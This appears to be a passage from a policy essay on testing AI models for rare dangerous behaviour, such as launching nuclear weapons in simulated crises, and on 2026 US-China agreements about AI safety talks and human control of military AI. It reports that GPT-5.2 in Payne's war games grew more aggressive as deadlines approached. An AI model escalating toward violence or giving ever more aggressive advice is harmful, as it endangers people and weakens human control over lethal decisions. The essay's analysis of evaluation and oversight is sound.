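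Ruling out rare behaviour takes a lot of testing. If an evaluator runs a crisis 300 times and the model never launches a nuclear weapon, she can be about 95 percent confident that it would launch one in less than 1 percent of runs of that crisis. She learns much less about other crises. For example, someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's games without a deadline would have thought it fairly restrained.

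Evaluators therefore need to try many versions of a situation, and they need access to the right system. Jensen and colleagues tested models that the public could already use. Only someone with access to a company's unreleased models could find a danger before release, or check that the version the company tests is the one it later sells. A company's rivals, or a foreign government, would also like to see what such an evaluator sees. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem for weapons inspectors.

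### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials supported the talks partly because they would reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may help win support in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to reveal as little as possible.

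In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. They also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on his speech, adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

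Sharing test methods is a modest step that does not require either government to show the other its best models. It could still be useful, because a warning is harder to dismiss as a trick when both governments trust the test behind it.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad.

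The agreement is vague and, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, does not appear in any written statement from the talks. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. That article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

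Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Even a clear rule would leave this problem, because a person with two minutes to approve an attack may have little influence over the decision. If the system behaves like GPT-5.2 in Payne's games, its advice could also become more aggressive as time runs out.

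Contacts between the two militaries have also grown. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss communication in a crisis, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. Progress on a written agreement to prevent accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree about it. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported all this in early December, shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year.

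These measures resemble the 1963 hotline more than the 1972 treaties. They could prevent a misunderstanding, but none limits the number of chips, the power of a model or the speed of development.
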